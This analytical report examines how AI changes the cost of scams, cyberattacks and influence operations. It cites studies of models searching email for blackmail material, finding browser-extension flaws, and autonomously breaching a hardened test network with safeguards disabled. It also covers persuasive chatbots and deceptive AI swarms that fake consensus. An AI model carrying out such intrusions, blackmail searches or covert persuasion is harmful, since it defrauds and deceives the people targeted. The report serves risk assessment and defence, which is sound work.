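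Scammers who rely on unpaid contact compete with many others doing the same. In Gallup's survey, 41% of adults said they faced an attempted scam at least once a day. Together with the estimate of 15.1 million victims, that implies at least 2,500 contacts per victim. This is a rough average, because some victims find the scam themselves, for instance by buying from a fake shop. At 3 cents each, which is what Czybik and colleagues paid for a personalised email, 2,500 contacts would cost $75. At the price of old-fashioned spam, they would cost about 2 cents. Contact is therefore nearly free only when little work goes into each one.

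Scammers also target people who have already been defrauded. In "False Witness", another case from OpenAI's report, scammers posed as lawyers and as IC3 and offered to recover lost money for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, some of which victims may have lost in the original scam. Having paid one scammer is the kind of sign that Herley's attacker needs to identify viable targets. But these people have less money left to take, and a gang that relies on them can't grow much faster than the number of people defrauded in earlier scams.

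### Getting the money out

Having victims make the payment themselves lets scammers avoid part of the money-mule problem that Herley described. Victims did this in about half of the scams in Gallup's survey, most often through a payment app. In two-thirds of all the scams in the survey, the victim recovered nothing.

Banks can still stop some payments if they act quickly. In 2025, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money handled 3,900 cases. Thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion, and banks froze 58% of it. At that rate, a thief must steal more than $2 to keep $1. But those cases were only about 0.4% of the complaints that IC3 received, so very few thieves face such losses.

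One of the team's cases shows how a mule account can fail. In March 2025, scammers tricked an older property buyer in Missouri into wiring over $1.3 million to a bank account. The account's owner was also a scam victim, and the scammers had told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon lost over $6 million in a similar fraud, and the money went to the same account. The account's bank recognised it, and the city's bank recalled the transfer. The scammers may have reused the account because accounts that can take such large sums are hard to find, though they may just have been careless.

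Cryptocurrency makes collection easier because no bank can recall a payment once the victim has sent it. Cryptocurrency featured in 54% of all losses reported to the FBI and 74% of those that involved AI. The gang still has to launder the money, but that seems possible on a very large scale. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years. A shortage of money mules therefore limits these scams less than it limits the thefts Herley considered.

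Whether launderers and mules charge a percentage or a flat fee also affects which thefts are worthwhile. A launderer who takes 20% leaves the gang with $80 from a $100 theft and $80,000 from a $100,000 theft, so both can be worthwhile. If receiving each payment costs a flat $400, the $100 theft loses money. Some scammers send couriers to collect cash or gold from victims' homes, which is expensive and risky. The FBI received about 725 complaints about gold couriers, with an average loss of about $430,000. Victims who paid through cryptocurrency machines lost about $29,000 on average. The median loss in Gallup's survey, where payment apps were the most common way to pay, was $500. The comparison is loose because people who lose more are more likely to complain to the FBI, but it is consistent with scammers using expensive collection methods only for large sums.

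### Cheaper labour and smaller thefts

AI has not brought the cost of each additional victim of a large scam close to zero, and it would hardly matter to the gangs if it did. Suppose human conversation costs a gang $1,000 for each victim who pays, including the time spent on people who don't, and a model could do the same work for $50. The average loss in the FBI's investment fraud complaints was about $118,500, so the $950 saving would be less than 1% of what the gang takes. The saving would matter more if the victim had only $500 to lose. The gang would then lose $500 with human conversation but make $450 with the model, before the cost of reaching the victim and collecting the money.

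This is the best argument for taking the fall in cost seriously. It implies that long, personal scams will spread to people who were not previously worth a scammer's time. The "Date Bait" network may be an early case. OpenAI thinks it probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' own messages suggest that it took in thousands of dollars a day. If both figures are right, the average victim probably lost hundreds of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the scammers' claims.

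The FBI's figures show no such shift so far. The average loss per investment fraud complaint was about $115,500 in 2023, slightly less than in 2025. Complaints that mention AI involve larger losses than the rest, mainly because so many of them concern investment fraud. Excluding investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

But the FBI would probably miss much of a rise in small thefts. According to Gallup, victims reported only 3% of scams under $125 to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. This is Wall's de minimis trap again. Gallup also found that small thefts are already common, with 56% of scams costing the victim $500 or less. Many of these are scams such as fake shops, which need little conversation, so the figure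 alone doesn't show that AI has changed anything. Repeating the survey each year and asking how long the scammer talked to the victim would help show whether it has.

Replacing workers with software would save gangs more than wages. A compound needs buildings, guards and protection from local officials, and police can raid it. The FBI helped Indian police make about 175 arrests in 2025, largely by going after call centres. A gang that runs on software has fewer people to arrest and can move more easily, and a small group could start one without a compound.

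All the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that gangs leave the final stage to senior staff, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. The researchers expect gangs to keep doing this, which seems right when the victim has $100,000. But a gang that takes $300 at a time loses little when a model mishandles one conversation, so it has less reason to pay a specialist. Without one, its remaining costs would mainly be those of reaching people and collecting the money.

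If scams move towards smaller losses, dollar totals will understate the harm. In Gallup's survey, 58% of victims with household incomes under $80,000 a year called the loss a moderate or severe hardship. A woman in her sixties who lost $100 to a fake job offer said the money could have paid for a month's petrol or a phone bill, and that her family already relied on food pantries.

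## Cyberattacks and the cost of adapting to each victim

Fraud victims often send the money themselves, but someone who breaks into computers has to get past each victim's defenses and then find something worth money. Both tasks differ from one victim to the next. Until recently, only a person could adapt to those differences, so attackers either spent a great deal on a few victims or treated millions alike.

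### Breadth and depth

Carlini and colleagues call these two strategies depth and breadth. An attacker who wants depth may put enormous effort into one bank, while one who wants breadth writes a single program that harms millions of machines in the same way, even though each is worth little. These are roughly Herley's non-scalable and scalable attacks. Hardly anyone can combine them, so most people have never had to worry about a skilled attacker studying them personally.

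An attacker who uses the same threat against everyone earns less from some victims. Ransomware, for example, locks people's files because almost everyone wants their files back. But people who have backups or keep everything in the cloud have little reason to pay. Some of them probably have messages or photographs that they would pay more to keep private, but somebody would have to go through each person's files to find out.

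In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues argued that language models would soon do that work and so end the trade-off. In their profit equation, models could raise the profit per victim by tailoring the attack to each one, and could lower the cost of finding weaknesses enough to make software with few users worth attacking.

The same researchers argued that models' mistakes would protect hardly anyone. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the gain. This is true as long as failures are cheap and go unnoticed. A failed attempt that sets off an alarm can ruin the whole operation.

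### What it costs to search one person's files

Carlini and colleagues tested this tailoring on about half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A standard tool for spotting sensitive data found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, and slightly under 70% of its reports were correct. A language model found more than 600 for $60 to $100, and over 95% of its reports were correct. They calculated that the model is the better value if a password is worth more than 40 cents.

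Finding secrets that no search term would reveal costs far more. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It compared one man's messages to a colleague with his messages to his wife and correctly concluded that he was having an affair with the colleague. Running this search on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. If the affair was the only secret worth using, the search would have cost several thousand dollars per potential victim. A blackmailer would still have had to get the man to pay.

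A search of a million images from the web had similar economics. At about one cent per image, it cost roughly $10,000 and found 12 pictures containing real financial information, or more than $800 for each. Carlini and colleagues accept that such attacks were not profitable in 2025, but they expect falling prices to change that. They point out that GPT-4o mini was over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and better at finding passwords. If the search that uncovered the affair became 100 times cheaper, each find would cost tens of dollars. That figure covers only the search, and blackmail victims may still refuse to pay.

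Attackers who use models also no longer need to adapt their tools to each new language. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the standard tool found only 21 passwords in each language, less than a tenth of the number it found in English. The model's results varied by no more than 6% across ten languages. People whose language once gave them some protection from automated searches have probably lost that protection.

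In another experiment, a model operated a bank's website, adapting to its menus and forms, and ordered a $500 transfer. The computing cost about $3. But the bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients by a second route, so a real attempt would have failed at that step. Adapting the attack to the bank had become cheap, but getting the money out was still the hard part, as it was for Herley's password thieves.

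### Flaws in software that few people use

The other half of the argument concerns unpopular software, which attackers have mostly ignored because it has too few users to be worth the effort. Honest researchers also have little reason to examine it, since small projects rarely pay for bug reports and finding their flaws earns no recognition. Such software may therefore contain many simple flaws that nobody has looked for.

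Carlini and colleagues picked 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine their code, which cost $270 in total. Each cost in the table is that total divided by the number of results at that stage.

| Result | Number | Model cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Extensions examined | 200 | $1.35 |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 54 | $5 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 19 | $14 |
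| Confirmed, with high severity | 3 | $90 |

The table leaves out the researchers' own work. Models at the time couldn't reliably test whether a flaw was real, so people checked all 54 by hand. If each check took an hour of labour at $50, the checks would add $2,700 and raise the cost of finding each serious flaw from $90 to $990. Much of the added money would be spent on false alarms. Carlini and colleagues expected the cost of checking to fall close to zero once models could do it.

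By the profit equation, an attacker who spends $990 to find a flaw in an extension with 500 users, and whose attack works on a tenth of them, needs about $20 from each of the 50 victims to break even. If finding the flaw cost $90, the attacker would need less than $2 from each. The researchers thought the attack was very unlikely to be profitable at the time. Companies with millions of users paid an average of $501 for a report of this kind of flaw, and one that exposes a few hundred people must be worth much less.

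They also wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions. Only one replied, and that developer fixed the flaw. A flaw in an obscure program may therefore remain unfixed long after somebody has found it, which gives an attacker more time to earn back the cost.

### Breaking into a company network for $168

Models have become good at finding new flaws in popular software since 2025, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that they were not yet good at it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, which Irregular calls "Elite".

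The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can get through an entire simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of these networks. Earlier ones contained a weak route planted for the model to find, but Zero Energy did not. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that it follows many recommended practices for defence.

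GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the quickest took just over five hours and cost $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. Nobody was defending the network while the model worked, and a setup error gave it a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also switched off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results therefore don't reflect the model's performance in public use. A criminal would need to get round those safeguards or find an equally capable model without them, and either would add to the criminal's costs.

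The model has to study each network afresh, so the $168 is a cost per network and the attack is not scalable in Herley's strict sense. But an attack on large companies hardly needs to be scalable to be profitable. If only one real attempt in 100 succeeded, each breach would cost $16,800 in model usage, which is small next to what a large company might lose. The trade-off between breadth and depth has therefore become much weaker for attackers who target companies. Those who target individuals gain less, because it would not be worth spending $168 on an attempt to steal from someone with $200 in the bank.

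### Where the added risk comes from

We can't infer from an attack's lower cost how much more harm to expect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the organisation SaferAI, is one of the first attempts to estimate the increase. The team built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model divides the attack into steps and starts from a baseline, drawn from past cases and security firms' data, in which attackers use little or no AI.

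The team then estimated how much AI would change each number. For one kind of attack, it asked nine cybersecurity experts what they would expect from an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other kinds, the team used estimates from language models playing the part of experts. Simulations then combined the numbers, with their uncertainty, into expected damage per year.

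AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models, and none of the four factors in the expected-harm formula was the main cause. Because the factors multiply, a 50% increase in each would raise expected damage about fivefold. Cheaper attempts on their own might raise only one factor, which counts against ranking cyber threats mainly by marginal cost. AI may also let an attacker reach a larger or better-defended victim, which would raise the harm per success even if the number of victims didn't rise.

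The estimates are weakest for the quantities where marginal cost matters most, such as the number of attackers and attempts. The human experts disagreed far more about these quantities than about the chance of success, and the language models gave lower estimates of them than the humans did. SaferAI's team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. The benchmark scores it used for current AI date from 2025, well before models could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test.

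### How extra defences can offset extra attempts

Defenders can respond to more attempts with more defences, and there is a mathematical reason to think this may work well. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with several defences, all of which an attacker must get through. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the chance of at least one breach as

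L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where p is the chance that a single defence fails, n is the number of defences and N is the number of attempts. An attempt succeeds only if every defence fails, which has a probability of p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The chance that all N attempts fail is therefore (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that at least one gets through.

Lohn's main example uses weak defences that each fail 43% of the time. If an attacker makes five attempts against ten of these defences, the chance of a breach is about 0.1%. With a million attempts, ten defences would almost certainly fail, but 25 would bring the chance back below 0.1%. Fifteen more defences can make up for 200,000 times as many attempts because each one cuts the success rate of every attempt to 43% of what it was, so the attacker needs 2.3 times as many attempts to get the same result.

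| Defences | Chance of a breach in 5 attempts | Chance of a breach in 1 million attempts | Average attempts per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | Almost 100% | 13 |
| 10 | 0.1% | Almost 100% | 4,600 |
| 25 | Almost 0 | 0.07% | 1.5 billion |

The cost per victim depends on the last column. If an attempt costs $1, a breach costs the attacker about $13 against a target with three defences, $4,600 against one with ten and $1.5 billion against one with 25. Even if AI cut the price of an attempt to a hundredth of a cent, breaching the target with 25 defences would cost about $150,000.

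These results are very sensitive to p, and the 43% is an illustration, not a measurement. If more capable attackers made each defence fail 80% of the time, an attack would get through 25 defences after about 265 attempts on average. Keeping the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds to 0.1% would take 93 defences. Lohn notes that weakening the defences has the same effect as an exponential increase in attacks. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened network every time, so that network's defences did very little to stop it while nobody was watching. The number of defences is therefore of little use unless we also know how well each one works against current models.

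### When attempts and defences are not independent

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Lohn contrasts this with older automated attacks such as worms, where every copy tries the same thing, so a defence that stops one usually stops them all. AI agents can vary what they do, but a million agents running on the same model may well try similar things. In that case they amount to far fewer than a million independent attempts, and the defender is safer than the formula implies.

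The calculation also assumes that the defences are independent of one another, which probably errs in the other direction by overstating the protection they give. A company may buy several products from one supplier, or give one administrator control of all of them. If one attempt in 10,000 found a shared weakness that bypassed every defence, a million attempts would find it about 100 times, whether the company had 25 defences or 50. Lohn treats all defences as equally strong, which makes the results slightly pessimistic for the defender but doesn't account for shared weaknesses.

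An attacker who learns is a bigger problem for the formula. Lohn works out a version in which an attacker who has got past a defence once can always get past it again. The attacker can then work through the defences one at a time instead of beating them all in a single attempt. If there are n defences and the attacker has a probability p of getting past each one, the expected number of failed attempts is n(1 − p)/p. For 25 defences that each fail 43% of the time, that is about 33, compared with about 1.5 billion attempts without learning.

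Against such an attacker, defences mainly give somebody time to notice the attack. Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of spotting each attempt, and repairs everything after spotting an attacker, the chance of even one breach is below 5%. Doubling the number of defences reduces that chance to about two in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers raises it only to about 9%.

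But the same equation makes a breach almost certain if quieter attackers cut the chance of spotting an attempt from 5% to 2.5%. If nobody is watching, every attacker who keeps trying eventually gets in, however many defences there are. Nobody was watching in AISI's test, so its result is compatible with Lohn's view that layered defences can work. A useful next test would put an alert security team on the same network and measure how much the cost per breach rises.

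Some of Lohn's simplifications favour the attacker. For example, when a company changes a password or fixes a flaw after one intrusion, it also stops other attackers who were using the same password or flaw, and the model leaves this out. The model also leaves out attackers sharing what they learn, and this omission favours the defender. Lohn thinks attackers would be reluctant to share widely because defenders might be listening.

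AI may also speed up attacks less than it speeds up other kinds of work. Some attacks have to wait for an employee to read an email, and the network connection limits how fast stolen files can be copied. Attackers also often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can slow them further, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### Targets with few defences

Lohn's result is encouraging for a bank or a power company, which can afford many layers of defence and people to watch them. A small firm can't, because each extra layer costs money and gets in the way of people's work. Some systems, such as a public web service, may have few defences between them and the attacker even when the owner is careful.

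An attacker who wants many victims can target weakly defended organisations. A million attempts that would have a 0.07% chance of breaching one organisation with 25 defences could instead be spread over 200,000 organisations with three defences each, at five attempts per organisation. Each organisation would then have a 34% chance of being breached, so the attacker could expect about 68,000 victims.

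If these organisations each had six defences instead of three, the expected number of victims would fall sharply, to about 6,200. But if AI then made attempts ten times cheaper and the attacker made ten times as many, the number would rise to about 54,000. Weakly defended organisations would have to keep improving their defences just to stay as safe as they were, and they have the least money and expertise to do it.

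Many potential victims, like Herley's careless internet users, have been safe until now because nobody had the time to attack them. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in November 2026 that this protection is disappearing. He said the danger comes from weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" that attackers can now find and use on a huge scale, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

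Defenders also use AI to find flaws. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. This mostly helps people who use popular software and install updates, and does nothing for users of a browser extension whose developer doesn't answer email. Lowering the cost of finding flaws may therefore make popular software safer and obscure software more dangerous, which would shift harm towards the small targets that Carlini and colleagues worried about.

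### Many cheap attacks and one very large theft

The best evidence that cheaper attempts lead to more attacks comes from another NCSC warning. On 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, affecting organisations in several sectors. Attackers had combined automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

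The agency's explanation fits the argument about marginal cost. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, it said that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new and that the AI tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. Compared with a person, the tools worked faster, searched everything, learned immediately from failure and were cheap to run in large numbers. They could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency also expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

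It is unclear how much harm the rise has caused, because the NCSC gave neither a number of victims nor a total loss, and attempts can rise much more than the number of victims. Earlier the same month, when Horne spoke, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Both statements can be true, since one concerns attacks that use AI and the other the use of newly found flaws, but together they suggest that any surge in damage was still at an early stage.

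The NCSC's findings also suggest that defence is still possible at a reasonable cost. The agency thinks good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It also describes the current tools as noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although future ones may be quieter. In Lohn's model of attackers who learn, that noise keeps well-defended organisations safe, and quieter tools would matter more than a further fall in the cost of an attempt.

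The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is at the other extreme. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The amount stolen equals about 30% of the internet crime losses people reported to the FBI in 2025.

The theft took months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance, according to the company's own investigation, which Futurism reported on in November. It was therefore not a cheap, automated attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that hijacking the tool was the only new step and that the others needed no AI. If so, Binance's use of AI mattered more than any effect AI had on the thieves' costs.

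Those costs would hardly have affected the decision to attack anyway. Nobody has published what the operation cost, but if it was $10 million, that was less than 0.2% of the proceeds, and the theft would still have been very profitable at ten times the cost. A ranking by marginal cost per victim would put this kind of attack near the bottom because it takes months of skilled work to harm one company. Yet this theft caused the same loss as 126,000 thefts of $50,000 each.

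Cheaper attacks could still make such thefts more common by letting more groups attempt them. Suppose ten groups can try, and each has a 1% chance of success a year, for an expected loss of $630 million a year. If AI brought the number of groups to 100 and the newcomers were half as likely to succeed, the expected loss would rise to about $3.5 billion a year. Almost all of that increase would come from groups that previously lacked the skill or staff to try, and the number of victims would still average less than one a year.

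## Influence operations and the cost of reaching and persuading people

The cost per victim of an influence operation, a covert attempt to sway public debate or political decisions, depends on whom we count as a victim. These victims are harder to identify than those of theft or hacking. Millions of people may scroll past a false post without believing it, and an operation that changed an election would affect people who never saw the post.

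### Four costs

The operator has to produce a message, get people to see it, change what some of them think, and turn enough changed minds into a different outcome, such as a lost election or an abandoned policy.

| Step | What the operator pays for | Who might be a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a message | Writers or a language model | Nobody yet |
| Getting it seen | Accounts, followers, advertising, media contacts | People who receive abuse or threats |
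| Changing a mind | Conversation, repetition, trust | People the operation deceives |
| Changing an outcome | Enough changed minds in the right place | Everyone who lives with the result |

It seems reasonable to count as victims the people whom an influence operation deceives, either about the facts or about who is talking to them. This excludes readers who ignore a post, since they are targets of a failed attempt. It also excludes people who change their minds after hearing true facts from an honest speaker, as they might from a campaigner or charity, because they have lost nothing.

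### The cost of writing a post

Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) was one of the first public attempts to estimate how much money AI saves a propagandist. Musser estimated from press reports and job advertisements, mostly about Russian operations, that writers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and produced between 5 and 25 posts an hour, for an average of about 44 cents per post. A language model could write a post for about a cent at 2023 prices, so a propagandist who spent $1,000 to set up the model would recover the money after about 2,330 posts.

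Musser thought that most propagandists would still want a person to check the model's drafts. Checking pays when

(w ÷ (α × L) + c) ÷ p < w ÷ L

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster it is to generate and review a draft than to write a post, c is the model's cost per draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Since c is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If one draft in four is usable, reviewing has to be more than four times as fast as writing.

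Suppose a handwritten post costs 44 cents and reviewing is five times as fast as writing. Each AI-generated draft then costs 1 cent to generate and 8.8 cents to review. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a usable post costs about 13 cents, a saving of 70%. If only a quarter are usable, it costs about 39 cents, a saving of 11%. If only a fifth are usable, it costs 49 cents, which is more than writing the post by hand.

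Musser ran this calculation thousands of times with different values for the unknowns. On average, the model became worth using once 25% of its drafts were usable, though the threshold could plausibly be from 12% to 51%. A highly reliable model cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. With 75% of drafts usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million. Three countries appear to have exceeded 10 million posts in the partial data Twitter released for 2018 to 2021.

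Developers can watch for propaganda and ban the accounts that generate it. Musser assumed that each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If no other model were available, writing by hand would become cheaper once the developer caught about 4% of outputs. But a propagandist can also download an open model and run it without monitoring. If the open model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign, because beyond that point the propagandist would switch to the open model.

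Model prices have fallen a lot since then. GPT-4, the most expensive model Musser considered, cost about a quarter of a cent per short post. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4o mini at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price, which works out at over 400 posts for a cent. This makes little difference to an operation that pays people to check every draft. In the example above, a free model would only lower the cost of a usable post from 13 cents to 12. The bigger saving comes when models become reliable enough to post unchecked, which cuts the cost of writing to almost nothing.

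But writing the posts may never have been the main expense. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than the posts do, but the model leaves that cost out.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of reaching people and persuading them. They ran two survey experiments with 10,417 participants. Some talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, some watched a video of a person arguing for it, and the rest saw something unrelated. In the first experiment, the policy was letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. In the second experiment, which used real campaign advertisements, a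 newer model and three issues, the chatbot again had no consistent advantage.

Unlike people in a paid survey, voters can ignore the chatbot, so the researchers looked at three ways to recruit people to talk to it. They placed an ordinary ad on Meta's platforms, then one that offered $1 for a conversation, and estimated the cost of using Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The ad with the $1 offer reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, fewer than one for every 100 people reached.

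| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Ordinary video advertising | No conversation | $100 |

The chatbot figure in the last column assumes that one conversation in 20 permanently changes someone's mind, in line with the 5-point effect. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who now supports a policy but may not vote differently.

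Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. If the model had been free to run, the $74 would have fallen to $73. Nearly all the money went on getting people to talk to the chatbot, so cheaper models would hardly reduce the cost.

By Musser's figures, AI cuts the cost of a post by about 98%, and by Chen and colleagues' figures, it cuts the cost of a persuaded voter by between 26% and 52%. Musser compared the cost of producing text with AI and with paid writers, whether or not anyone reads it. Chen and colleagues compared what chatbots and professional video ads cost per lasting change of opinion. We can't derive one figure from the other, but together they suggest that most of the saving on text disappears once an operator has to pay for attention.

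Even the smaller saving is doubtful. Chen and colleagues got $100 for ordinary advertising by assuming that a video ad has only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, where people are distracted, but they assumed that the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. With 14%, ordinary advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbot.

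### Chatbots have become better persuaders

Newer chatbots have outperformed campaign ads, which earlier ones only matched. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports similar experiments with newer models and 19,145 participants. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by nearly 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for an ad from the earlier study. If the lasting effect also grew by half, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to about $49. Better persuasion would therefore save an operator far more than cheaper text would, though the operator would still have to pay to start each conversation.

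In the largest set of experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and over a third of its effect remained after a month. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added less than one percentage point. Telling the model to present facts and evidence had a much larger effect, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

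People with little money can get some of these gains. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several possible replies from a small open model would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among them. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Building the predictive model is a fixed cost, and operators who share the model can spread that cost over many campaigns.

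The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people, since telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Many participants were therefore misinformed by claims that may not have been needed to persuade them, which makes it hard to say how many of the people a chatbot persuades are its victims.

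Models now also persuade better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with opponents including winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, so its advantage seems to come from producing more information in the same time. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

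These results imply that using a model makes the conversation itself much cheaper. The debaters earned £30 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation would cost about £7, or roughly $9, in basic pay. The chatbot conversations in Chen and colleagues' first study cost 5 cents each. Those were shorter, but the model would still be far cheaper at ten times that price. The advertising that brings each person in adds $3.63, for a total of about $12.60 with a debater and $3.68 with the model. The total cost per person therefore falls by a factor of about 3.4, much less than the cost of the conversation does.

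Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) describe attention as a critical bottleneck, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long political argument with a machine. Their experiments provide some evidence that people are willing to, since participants stayed for seven exchanges on average even though they could leave after two and still be paid.

### AI swarms

An operator could earn people's attention instead of paying for it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that do this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep the same identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can operate across several platforms.

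Such agents could join an online community, talk about ordinary things for months and gain followers before mentioning politics. Several of them could then express the same opinion in different words, as if each had reached it independently. People often judge what is reasonable by what others seem to think, so a false impression of agreement might change minds that a single argument would not. The agents could also test many versions of a message and repeat whichever worked. If these tactics succeeded, they would lower the cost of both reaching and persuading people.

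Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran manually. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome some of the limits of human staff. It might, but another, less worrying explanation is that most people outside a small, receptive audience never notice propaganda or don't care about it. Cheaper agents alone would not change that. If many operators ran swarms at once, they would also compete for the same limited attention.

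The warning is about harms that could happen, depending on how platforms respond. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses the risk in Africa, campaigns that combine people and AI are more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations still depend on networks of people with local roots. A swarm also has to keep its accounts. OpenAI found that the operators of one Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days.

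### How far real operations spread

OpenAI's threat reports offer a partial check on these fears. The company rates the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo designed so researchers could compare operations quickly. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories by how far an operation's material spreads. The right-hand column shows OpenAI's ratings for some of the operations it described in 2026.

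| Category | How far the operation spreads | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Two Chinese campaigns about US technology policy |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Russia's Rybar network; a fake Russian think tank |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Articles in Argentine and African news outlets |
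| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | A Russian front organisation in Latin America |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | |

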